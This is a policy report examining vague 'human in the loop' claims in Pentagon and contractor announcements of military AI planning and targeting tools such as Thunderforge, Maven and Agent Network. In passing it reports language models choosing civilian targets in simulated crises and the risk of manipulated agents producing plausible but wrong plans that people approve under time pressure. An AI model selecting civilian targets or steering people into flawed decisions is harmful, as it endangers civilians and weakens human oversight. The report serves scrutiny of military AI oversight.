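# "Human in the loop" claims in US military announcements of generative AI: what they say and what they leave out

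## What "human in the loop" means and where the Pentagon's rules apply

A human in the loop is a person who must act before a machine can complete some step. US defense agencies and their contractors use the phrase when they describe generative AI, meaning systems that write text, code or plans on request. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) has brought such systems into military planning, intelligence analysis and the choice of targets. The phrase implies that people still make the important decisions. How much human control it implies depends on which step the speaker means, and speakers often don't specify the step.

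In June 2026, an unnamed defense official said that department policy keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. To disprove this, an outsider would have to find a critical operational decision made with no human in the loop, but the official did not say which decisions count as critical, which person has to act, or what that person has to do. An officer who approved a list of forty targets without reading it would satisfy the claim, as would one who read every file first.

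The official then said that the military's use of autonomous capabilities has always had a human operator in the loop, and cited Directive 3000.09, the department's published policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive contains no such statement, and it does not apply to most of the software that now helps military staffs plan.

### In the loop, on the loop, oversight

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot complete a given step until a person acts. It has a human on the loop if it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Human oversight is a looser term for any supervision by people before, during or after the system acts, so it would include an audit a month later.

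A single system can fit all of these descriptions at once. Suppose a headquarters uses software to help plan the resupply of an island garrison. The software continuously pulls in ship positions, weather and intelligence reports while an analyst watches the feed and can cut off a bad source, so the analyst is on the loop for that step. Overnight, the software drafts four candidate plans unwatched. Planners read the drafts in the morning and rework one of them, which is oversight after the fact. Finally, the commander picks a plan, and the software cannot send the order to the ships until the commander signs, so a human is in the loop only for the release of the order.

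A press officer could truthfully say that this system keeps a human in the loop, but a reader might well conclude, wrongly, that a person had decided which intelligence reports mattered or which plans were worth drafting. The phrase is informative only if the speaker also names the step at which the human is involved.

In the older debate about autonomous weapons, everyone understood that "human in the loop" referred to one act, the selection and engagement of a target. The phrase is now also applied to planning, which has dozens of steps, without specifying which of them it covers.

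It also matters whether a system's design, its operating procedure, or both keep a person in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, able to intervene while the drone runs the whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security attributes this to the combination of system design and operating procedure. A software restriction and a written procedure can look identical in a demonstration, but a commander can change the procedure far more easily.

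### How a staff gets from intelligence to a plan

Military staffs turn information into decisions along two connected tracks. On the planning track, a commander receives a mission from a higher headquarters. Intelligence officers describe the enemy, the ground and the civilians on it. Planners draft several candidate plans, called courses of action. The staff then plays each one out against the enemy's likely responses, which is called wargaming, and recommends one. The commander decides and the staff writes the orders.

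On the targeting track, analysts search imagery and other intelligence for objects of interest, identify them, and nominate some for attack. Lawyers and planners check the nominations against the law of war and the rules of engagement. Specialists match a weapon to each target, someone with the authority approves the strike, and analysts assess the damage afterwards. In practice, headquarters overlap and repeat these steps. A target list results from many small judgments that people, or now software, make well before anyone approves a strike.

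A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but does not itself fire a weapon. It can be used at almost any of these points. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes between these systems using an old model of command as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Some systems gather and display battlefield data, which helps with observing and orienting but still leaves the commander to think of the options. Others suggest courses of action, so the commander is deciding among options that somebody or something else thought of.

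Much of the newer software in this second group runs on large language models, programs that have learned from a vast body of text to continue the text they are given, which lets them answer questions, summarize reports and draft documents. A chatbot gives one reply to each prompt, while an agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data sources, without a prompt for each step. The user states a goal. The model writes a first action, such as a database search, and the surrounding software runs the search and returns the result. The model chooses the next action based on that result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

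This changes what the person has decided. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize ten reports has chosen those reports, but when someone asks an agent for a course of action, the agent may choose the reports, weigh them and drop some, and the person may see only the result.

Systems called "agents" differ in how much power they have. Drinkall distinguishes chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute commands, and agents with authority to act by themselves. An "agent" that works through twenty steps to draft a plan and then stops belongs in the second group.

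A model's suggestions matter even when a human must approve them. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which models acted for nations in conflict and chose what to strike. All three models tested selected civilian objects as targets in some runs. Gemini 2.5 did so an average of 0.90 times per simulation and Llama 3.1 did so 3.47 times. These were public models without military adaptation, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones, so the rates can't be applied to any system now in service. The gap between the models is the more lasting finding. Two commanders with the same duty to approve or refuse could face quite different proposals, depending on which model their supplier had installed.

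### Thunderforge, Maven and Agent Network

Three programs come up repeatedly in the Pentagon's claims about human control.

Thunderforge is a prototype system for planning and wargaming across a whole theater of war. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded the contract in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The unit says, in a description Drinkall quotes, that the system will "produce draft operations plans and orders" and automatically wargame courses of action, and that its first users will be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

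The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, built on software from the data company Palantir. It combines many streams of intelligence on one map-based screen. Its language-model tools include Maven Agent Studio, which gives users interactive assistants. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later, according to an estimate in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget.

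Agent Network is newer and the public knows less about it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office lists it among seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and describes it in one line as the development of AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Of the three, Maven is the clearest public example of how close decision support can come to the use of force. In Pentagon demonstrations described by CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets on live video. A user selects one and compares, by time, distance and fuel, the aircraft or other assets available to strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects, all from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work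 used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

Maven's selling point is its speed. CSIS reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS's view that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor or judgment may be right, but the staffing figures do not show it. Those 2,000 people were not all checking targets, and much of their effort went into collecting data, but some of them were in a position to notice a mistake. One person in the loop at the final step does not replace the checks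 that a larger group provides. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a conventional planning group, with its many kinds of expertise, has checks and balances built in.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The central rule of the 2023 version requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires the people who authorize or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

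The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to everyday phrases such as "human in the loop," so readers can see what the Pentagon permits.

| Category in the directive | Loop phrase | What the operator does | Extra senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | In the loop | Selects a target or a specific group of targets, which the weapon then engages | Not required |
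| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | On the loop | Watches, and can stop an engagement | Required, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous weapon system | Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets | Required, except for non-lethal force without physical impact, against equipment |

Even weapons in the first row can do a good deal on their own. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target before launch. So does a weapon system that finds possible targets, points them out to the operator and times the shot, as long as the operator controls which targets are selected. The operator can select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of a certain model.

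The lower rows show why the official's second claim fails. The directive provides a way to approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further human action, so it does not ban them. Three senior officials must agree before formal development and three before fielding, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. When the Pentagon announced the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense (2023) reported the explanation that the text sets requirements for such weapons but does not prohibit any particular one. Lawfare describes the belief in a ban as a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Defense Department. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, observed that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The policy sections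 and glossary of the 2023 directive do not contain it either.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard of judgment over the use of force calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, but not for manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy radars are emitting there, and releases a weapon that searches for radar signals has exercised this judgment, even though no person chose the particular radar the weapon hit.

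### The argument over "appropriate levels"

In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human involvement can differ across weapon systems, kinds of warfare and operational contexts, and even between functions of the same weapon. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has only seconds to respond, and could lose the ship if a person had to approve each interception. The directive is therefore less strict about supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. By contrast, people have hours or days to check a planned strike on a building. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 text to be adaptable to new technology.

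Critics reply that outsiders cannot tell what the standard requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who will determine it. The Arms Control Association wrote in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the requirement "has lacked a clear definition", and Just Security also found no formal or agreed definition.

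The critics somewhat overstate the gap in the directive about who decides what level of human judgment is appropriate. For an autonomous weapon that goes to senior review, the directive names the officials who must verify, before fielding, that its controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. In effect, those officials determine the level, but outsiders rarely learn what they determined. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Semi-autonomous weapons do not go through this review.

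The case for flexibility also shows only that the Pentagon should not set one level of human judgment for all weapons. The Pentagon could still set a written level for each weapon, specifying the step that requires judgment, the person who exercises it and the minimum check, and then hold users to it. Without some such rule, "appropriate levels of human judgment" is hardly more testable than "human in the loop".

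Horowitz, who oversaw the directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing legislation enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. His recommendation suggests that the directive doesn't already guarantee this.

### Why planning software is mostly outside

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that drafts a campaign plan, summarizes intelligence or ranks targets for a human planner does not itself fire a weapon. On the ordinary reading, then, the requirement of appropriate human judgment does not apply to it, and neither do the directive's rules on testing, operator training and clear displays.

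The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out possible targets to an operator, so the directive covers that function when it is part of a weapon system. It probably does not cover much the same function running on a staff officer's screen in a headquarters, although the officer may be looking at far more targets.

Specialists disagree about how firm the boundary is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by function, as anything that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that directs drones and chooses their targets could meet that test just as the drone can. This argument is strongest for software that commands weapons directly and weak for a tool that only writes drafts, and CSIS itself presents the functional reading as an expansion of the directive's working scope. Just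 Security finds it unclear where agents that propose courses of action would fall. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a House proposal to extend the directive to planning and target-development software would be a "big change", which implies that such software is largely outside it today.

The law of war still binds a commander whose staff uses planning software. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reprints, also commit personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the use of AI generally. The word "appropriate" raises the same difficulty here as it does in the directive.

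### The 2026 order to revise

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new text, and the wording discussed above dates from January 2023. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should have a record of a revision even if the Pentagon announces it quietly.

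The memorandum also ordered a separate policy, again within 90 days, on the governance of AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. Rules for planning tools like Thunderforge could appear there instead of in Directive 3000.09, and some of them could be secret. The White House wants all AI in the national security agencies to be "controllable", and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition does not require the system to wait for a person, so a human on the loop would meet it, and someone who reviewed the outcomes afterwards might too.

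## How press releases describe the human role

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most planning software, so much of what the public knows about human control over that software comes from announcements by the Pentagon and its contractors. These announcements are short product introductions, with only a few sentences about the people who will use the software. The wording of those sentences matters because news reports often repeat it word for word.

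### Denials, assurances and specifications

A denial is a statement that the system does not do something, such as strike targets. An assurance is a statement that people remain in control, without details of who they are, at which step they are involved, or what they do. "Human judgment at the center" is an assurance. A specification is a statement of who is involved, at which step, and what that person must do before the work can continue.

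The announcements of Thunderforge and Agent Network contain no specification of the human role, so this example is invented: "The chief of plans must open the intelligence reports behind each course of action, and sign for it, before the software can send it to the commander." This claim is checkable, meaning that some stated record or test could show it to be false. An inspector could search the software's logs for a course of action that reached the commander unsigned, or signed by someone who had never opened the reports. A denial can also be checkable if its terms are clear, but an assurance rarely is, because almost any arrangement that includes a person would satisfy it.

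Analysts at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, offer a standard between the two. They define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override system outputs", either at the point of decision or through "upstream design authority". The second option is broad enough that an engineer who set the software's rules a year earlier might meet it. But the verbs are useful because they point to facts a press officer could state in a line or two, such as whether the person at the screen can see why the software made a recommendation and what happens if that person refuses it.

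### Two announcements of Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit and Scale AI both announced the Thunderforge contract on March 5, 2025. Their announcements described the same software but gave rather different accounts of the human role in it.

The unit's release describes people as users of the system. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* quotes passages in which the unit promises military planners "AI-assisted planning capabilities, decision support tools, and automated workflows". The Washington Times (2025) quotes more of the release, including a line about AI agents that "refine proposed courses of action" and a statement from the unit's director, Doug Beck, that the system will help the force plan and respond "at machine speed". None of these passages mentions oversight, approval or review.

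The unit left out human control, but Scale AI's two-minute post *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) refers to it three times. The company wants the United States to bring AI into large-scale military applications "under careful human supervision", and it promises "custom agentic workflows (always under human oversight)". The post ends by crediting future progress to "a combination of technology and critical human judgment". The first and last phrases are about the country's use of AI in general, so only the second is a promise about the product.

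In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (January 2026), Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of public sector, and Jared Jonker, its senior director for agentic warfare, write that planning agents will run "thousands of physics-based simulations overnight" to test the assumptions behind courses of action. The company's phrase includes the strong word "always," but "oversight" is too weak to show whether somebody watches the simulations run or only reads the results the next morning.

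Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* repeated the phrase, ending its report on the contract with the promise that the tools would be "always under human oversight". It also expected the language models to draft planning documents "for staff officers to review", which is more concrete than anything in Scale AI's post. The outlet inferred this from recent military experiments and noted that the day's announcements had disclosed few details. A reader could still come away picturing officers reviewing drafts without realizing that this detail came from the reporter.

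In an interview that day, Tadross gave a more useful description, one that identified the intended user. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), he said that the project would help commanders with planning and strategy and was not meant for front-line soldiers deciding whether to use weapons. This is less reassuring than it might seem, because a theater plan settles where ships and aircraft go and what they prepare to attack, and the people who later fire the weapons work within those choices.

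### What the agents do has changed faster than the promise

The value of promised oversight depends on what the software does, and accounts of that have varied. In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, an official at Indo-Pacific Command, told Defense One that his headquarters was using a language model to assess courses of action. He hoped it would eventually help the command understand "what's going on in the fight" (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). Later that year IEEE Spectrum described agents that critique war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked (excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*). By January 2026 Scale AI was writing about agents that help generate courses of action.

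The phrase "always under human oversight" applies equally to both uses, but the human role in them is very different. If an agent criticizes a plan that people wrote, a bad criticism wastes some of their time, and they can go back to the plan they understood. If the agent writes the plan, the planners' review may be the only check before a bad draft reaches the commander.

Bryce Goodman, who led Thunderforge for the Defense Innovation Unit, explained to IEEE Spectrum why the second case is hard. In beSpacific's excerpt, he warns that a language model can produce a plan that looks convincing until someone examines its reasoning and finds, for example, that it sends a warship through Australia. That error is easy to see on a map, but to catch a fuel estimate that does not support the route, a planner would have to work through the argument instead of judging whether the document reads well.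 As Goodman's warning suggests, oversight would have to include this kind of checking, but the March 2025 announcements do not promise it.

### Two meanings of "on the loop"

Scale AI has since published much more about the human role. Its white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) argues that speed requires commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Taken literally, this would be a large retreat from what most readers understand by human control, though parts of the paper describe a much smaller change.

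Early in the paper, the company describes people in the loop as approving every single action, and people on the loop as those to whom software presents "higher-level courses of action" for decision. But a commander who makes that decision is still in the loop for it. The change is in the staff work that led up to it. Tadross and Jonker sharpen the contrast by describing the commander in the loop as "manually reviewing every data packet", which they call a fatal bottleneck. It would be one, but commanders already have staffs and do not work that way.

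Later in the same paper, "on the loop" has its usual meaning: people supervise and set guardrails "rather than approving every action in real time". The examples are hypersonic missile defense, drone swarms and electronic warfare. Scale AI expects some systems to go further and run "off the loop" where communications fail. The paper therefore uses "on the loop" both for a commander who still picks the plan and for one who watches a machine act, so the claim that Thunderforge will put commanders on the loop doesn't make clear which role they will have.

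For planning, "human in the loop" seems to have the milder meaning. In the paper's Thunderforge case study, agents run many simulated scenarios and give planners a structured set, and the planners select options from it for the commander. Elsewhere Scale AI writes that "the commander still decides". This is the fullest account of the human role in any of Scale AI's texts on the system, but it leaves out what the planners must check before they select.

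The case study also describes removing some people from routine work. At present, specialists in operations research run the Pentagon's simulation models and interpret the results. With agents, Scale AI writes, planners could start the runs and extract the findings "without the help of specialists", which would free the specialists for harder problems. That may be worthwhile, but a planner typing requests in plain English may not be able to tell, as a specialist running the model by hand could, when it is being used for a question it wasn't built to answer.

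The paper mostly lists aims for confidence and traceability. Scale AI promises "validated, confidence-bound courses of action" but does not explain what the confidence refers to, or how anyone would establish that plans rated at 80 percent succeed about 80 percent of the time. It calls keeping decisions "traceable and auditable" a design challenge. Its most concrete proposals, in the discussion of testing, are "software-enforced human approvals" and logs of the path each agent took. Such approvals would put a human in the loop in the strict sense, but the company does not identify any step at which Thunderforge enforces one.

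In the paper, Scale AI also warns that an enemy who manipulates an agent could cause it to produce "plausible-but-wrong courses of action humans approve under tempo". In that scenario, a person is in the loop but still approves the bad plan. The company cautions against treating a model's written reasoning as proof, since a convincing rationale can hide an error, and asks for independent verification instead. If the company is right, a planning tool that displays its reasoning gives reviewers only a small part of what they need.

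The paper gives one example of a real specification, which tells commanders how many people to use and when, based on a test. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tried out software that spotted intruders on security cameras. The software did as well as human guards, or better, in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The center's written instructions therefore said commanders could halve the number of guards in daylight and at night, but should post the maximum number at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather, and consider turning the software off at those times. Writing the equivalent for a war plan would be much harder, because nobody can know in advance whether a plan is sound, whereas testers can check whether the software spotted an intruder. Even so, the Pentagon could say which parts of a plan the software handles badly and require more people to check those.

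### "Remains to be fully defined"

On June 22, 2026, Scale AI published four policy briefs on agentic warfare. In the introductory post, *Agentic Warfare*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) call the expert judgment of military operators "working on and in the loop" the only way to keep increasingly capable systems reliable. The unsigned brief on people, subtitled "The Humans are Central", lists three kinds of system that need human oversight: combat aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, sensor networks that direct themselves, and "agentic planning tools embedded in combatant commands". According to the brief, the human's exact role in each, including when people must exercise judgment and how they answer for the system's behavior, "remains to be fully defined".

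Thunderforge is a planning tool embedded in a combatant command, though the brief does not mention it. Fifteen months before the brief, the company promised in a 2025 post that the system's workflows would always be under human oversight. The two statements are compatible, since a company can sincerely promise oversight before anyone has worked out what it will involve. But together they make it unlikely that the company already had a detailed plan and left it out of the post for lack of room.

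The brief's remedy is to keep a person permanently either on or in the loop, to check that the output is accurate and deal with unusual cases. By allowing either arrangement, the brief leaves most of the human role undefined, because the two will work very differently when the person is tired, busy or away from the desk.

### The Agent Network release

In the same week, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project led by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, contains more text about human control than the 2025 announcements did.

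The release describes the software first, saying that agents will "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems", which means nobody prompts each search. Someone presumably decides what the agents should look for and which databases they may open, but the release does not mention that person. It also does not claim that a human is in the loop, or even on the loop, during the search itself.

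The agents then translate their findings into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". This step involves most of the judgment, since the agents have to discard much of what they read and work out what a commander could do about the rest. The Pentagon does not define "options", which could mean targets, ship movements or places to point a satellite. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* took it to mean targets, a reasonable reading since the release has "Targeting" in its title.

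The phrase "within seconds" applies to producing the options, not to the commander's decision, which could take an hour. But the Pentagon presents the purpose of the project as reducing the time it takes to identify a critical development "and act", and that time includes the commander's thinking.

The release then states that "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets". Evidence could refute this sentence more easily than any other in the release, since a single log entry of the software choosing and striking a target by itself would be enough. Because of the word "autonomously", the denial would still be true of software that ranks forty targets and waits for an officer to approve the list, so it leaves many steps of targeting open to the agents.

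The Pentagon adds in the same sentence that Agent Network "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". Software could ensure something like this, for instance by blocking any order sent without the commander's credentials, but the Pentagon doesn't describe such a mechanism. The phrase "every decision" is a bigger problem, because commanders don't decide which reports the agents discard. If "decision" means only the formal decisions that commanders already make, the claim is close to true by definition. Craig Martell, a former head of the office that runs Agent Network, told The Washington Times in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

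Being in charge can mean being responsible for decisions that other people make. Military commanders are in charge of what their staffs decide, including things they never hear about. If the Pentagon means "in charge" in this sense, its claim is sensible and probably true. But then the Pentagon is telling the public who will answer for a mistake, and not whether anyone is in a position to catch it beforehand.

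Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, makes a narrower claim, that the network gives commanders better information "while keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". This covers only targeting, and it replaces the commander with "human judgment", which could be an analyst's, a lawyer's or a general's. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee the month before, Stanley (2026) had described the Maven team as building tools that "amplify human judgment". That phrase describes what the software does for its users without assigning them any duty.

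In the last relevant sentence, the Pentagon promises that Agent Network "will be subject to rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. This promise is welcome, and it is the release's only reference to evidence. The Pentagon does not name the testers, the measures, a pass mark or a date, or commit to publishing results. Unlike in Scale AI's post, "oversight" here refers to supervision of the program, perhaps by test officials or Congress, not to a person watching what the agents produce. The stated aims of the testing are better mission performance and compliance with legal and ethical obligations. A system could improve performance in trials while its users accepted everything it offered, and the testers would find this out only if they measured how people reviewed the output.

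In a story carried by Washington Technology, a Pentagon intelligence security official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network and was describing the many agents that defense staff are now building for themselves. Agent Network ought to be easier to supervise because it is one centrally run program with a few contractors.

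### The announcements side by side

The table compares four announcements, including Scale AI's January 2026 post on planning and alerting agents. "Unstated" means that readers cannot tell from the wording. The last column gives the number of denials, assurances and specifications, in that order.

| Announcement | Who the human is | Which step the human controls | What the human does | Evidence offered | Count |
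|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit on Thunderforge, March 2025, as quoted by DefenseScoop and The Washington Times | "Military planners" | Unstated | Uses the tools; any duty to check is unstated | Unstated | 0, 0, 0 |
| Scale AI on Thunderforge, March 2025 | Unstated | Unstated | "Oversight", "supervision" and "judgment", with no further detail | Unstated | 0, 3, 0 |
| Tadross and Jonker on planning and alerting agents, January 2026 | Commanders and planners | Choice of a course of action, by implication | Sets "strategic intent" and decides; any duty to check is unstated | Mentions research on testing; no results | 0, 1, 0 |
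| Department of War on Agent Network, June 2026 | "Commanders" | "Every decision"; no particular step | Remains "in charge"; otherwise unstated | Promises future testing; no results | 1, 3, 0 |

That makes one denial, seven assurances and no specifications. The count involves some judgment. It includes the Pentagon's promise of testing and oversight as an assurance and excludes passing uses of "accountability". The January 2026 post's one assurance is that moving commanders onto the loop is "far from surrendering human control". The post's description of a commander who sets strategic intent is not counted as a specification, because Tadross and Jonker do not say what the software must wait for, or what happens if the agents' plan diverges from the commander's intent. A more generous reader might count it.

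The announcements are much more precise about speed. Agent Network is meant to deliver options in seconds. On its product page, Scale AI contrasts "decisions in days" today with a decision in minutes once agents connect the workflows "with human oversight". The Department of War describes Open Arsenal, an intelligence project in the same series as Agent Network, as "turning intel into weapons in hours, not years". This precision is unsurprising, because buyers want speed and it is easy to measure. But a company that can time a decision can also measure how long a person spent reviewing what went into it. Scale AI claims on the same product page that "every human decision is captured" to improve the system's future decisions.

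The best evidence in Scale AI's promotion of these tools also concerns speed, but it covers quality too. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of defense news, summarized an October Breaking Defense item on a new Scale AI eBook for senior military leaders. According to the summary, independent tests by an unnamed defense research organization found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. This counts in the tools' favor, because quality should have suffered if the teams had saved time by accepting poor work. But the result does not show how the teams would perform when the software makes a serious mistake, because an average score does not distinguish careful checking from drafts that happened to be good. The eBook itself discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it,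 as a risk that commands have to manage.

The safeguards missing from these press releases may still exist. A press release runs a page or so, is written for a general audience and has to avoid classified details, and a contractor may have built approval steps and logs that nobody thought worth announcing. For example, Stars and Stripes reported that the Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation for Thunderforge listed audit trails for AI recommendations among the capabilities it wanted, but Scale AI did not mention them when it announced that it had won the contract.

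## How contract notices and contract terms describe the human role

Contract documents may give more detail about human control than press releases do, as the audit trails in the Thunderforge solicitation suggest. Signed terms also carry more weight than a press release, because each side can hold the other to them. But the Pentagon publishes few signed terms, and most of the contract documents the public can easily find are not binding.

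### What the public can read

A solicitation describes what a buyer wants. Vendors answer it with proposals, and the product they deliver may differ from that description. When the Pentagon signs a large contract, it publishes a short paragraph, called an award notice, that gives the company, amount, type of agreement, place of work, expected completion date, source of the money and contracting office. The agreement itself sets out each side's duties, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish it. A clause usually becomes public only when a vendor releases it or somebody files it in court.

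For generative AI, the agreement is often an "other transaction", a deal for a prototype that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for ordinary federal purchases. An ordinary contract takes many of its terms from public standard clauses, while the parties to an other transaction negotiate their own. The Defense Innovation Unit reminds vendors of the legal conditions in a solicitation for a different project. A company outside the traditional defense industry must contribute significantly, or every participant must be a small or nontraditional firm, or sources outside the federal government must pay at least a third of the cost. These conditions cover who takes part and who pays, but not how people will use the product.

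Public spending records also give little detail. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* reports that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, and that the Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to the procurement database that did list them. Some details are still available through commercial services such as HigherGov, whose record of OpenAI's prototype agreement, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, shows that the Pentagon extended the work by a year, to June 2027, and raised the recorded value by one dollar. The record has fields for the congressional district where the work takes place and the agreement's exemption from cost accounting standards, but none for testing or human review.

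### What the Thunderforge solicitation asked for

The Defense Innovation Unit issued its Thunderforge solicitation on August 23, 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DIU Seeking Generative AI Tools for Thunderforge Effort*. The unit wanted to speed up joint planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment". It described the software as a way to "augment human planners and command staff" by producing drafts and helping generate options.

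The unit also made a more concrete request. DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* reports that, to help maintain human oversight, officials wanted staff to be able to review, modify, refine and compare the software's products easily. That is more than either March 2025 announcement offered. A planner who can compare two drafts is more likely to notice what one leaves out. Still, the unit was asking for a software feature, not for any conduct by users, and an officer who can easily review a draft may not do so.

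The solicitation may have given part of the checking to the software. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *DIU Seeking Gen AI Solutions to Accelerate, Enhance DOD Joint Planning*, the vendor's product must verify the accuracy of AI-supplied information and let human planners engage with the system. Automatic checks can catch many errors, but planners who know that the software has verified a figure have less reason to check it themselves. The Pentagon would therefore need to say which facts planners must still confirm independently.

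Under the solicitation, a successful prototype could lead to a follow-on production contract, open to other parts of the department and possibly much larger. Whatever Scale AI and the unit agreed about human review in the prototype could therefore become the starting point for that contract.

### The frontier AI awards of 2025

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon made prototype awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four companies make "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

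The notices for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe the work in one sentence, with nearly identical wording. According to the Department of War's notice for Anthropic, the company will develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities to address critical national security challenges" in warfighting and enterprise (office and business) domains. The Google notice, reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), contains the same grammatical error as Anthropic's. None of the three mentions human review, oversight or judgment.

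The announcement covering all four companies has no such language either. In it, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) says the awards will help the department develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". The office mentions the Maven Smart System only as one of several platforms where staff can already use embedded AI models. It does not explain what a Maven user must do with a model's answer.

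A notice that doesn't mention human review is weak evidence that the agreement omits it, because the Pentagon publishes notices to report spending. The notices also describe little of the work. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each of these three companies at award, about one percent of the ceiling. The notices use one sentence to describe everything the remaining 99 percent might pay for, which could range from drafting memos to helping plan a war.

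### "Any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a vendor's list of things customers agree not to do with its product.

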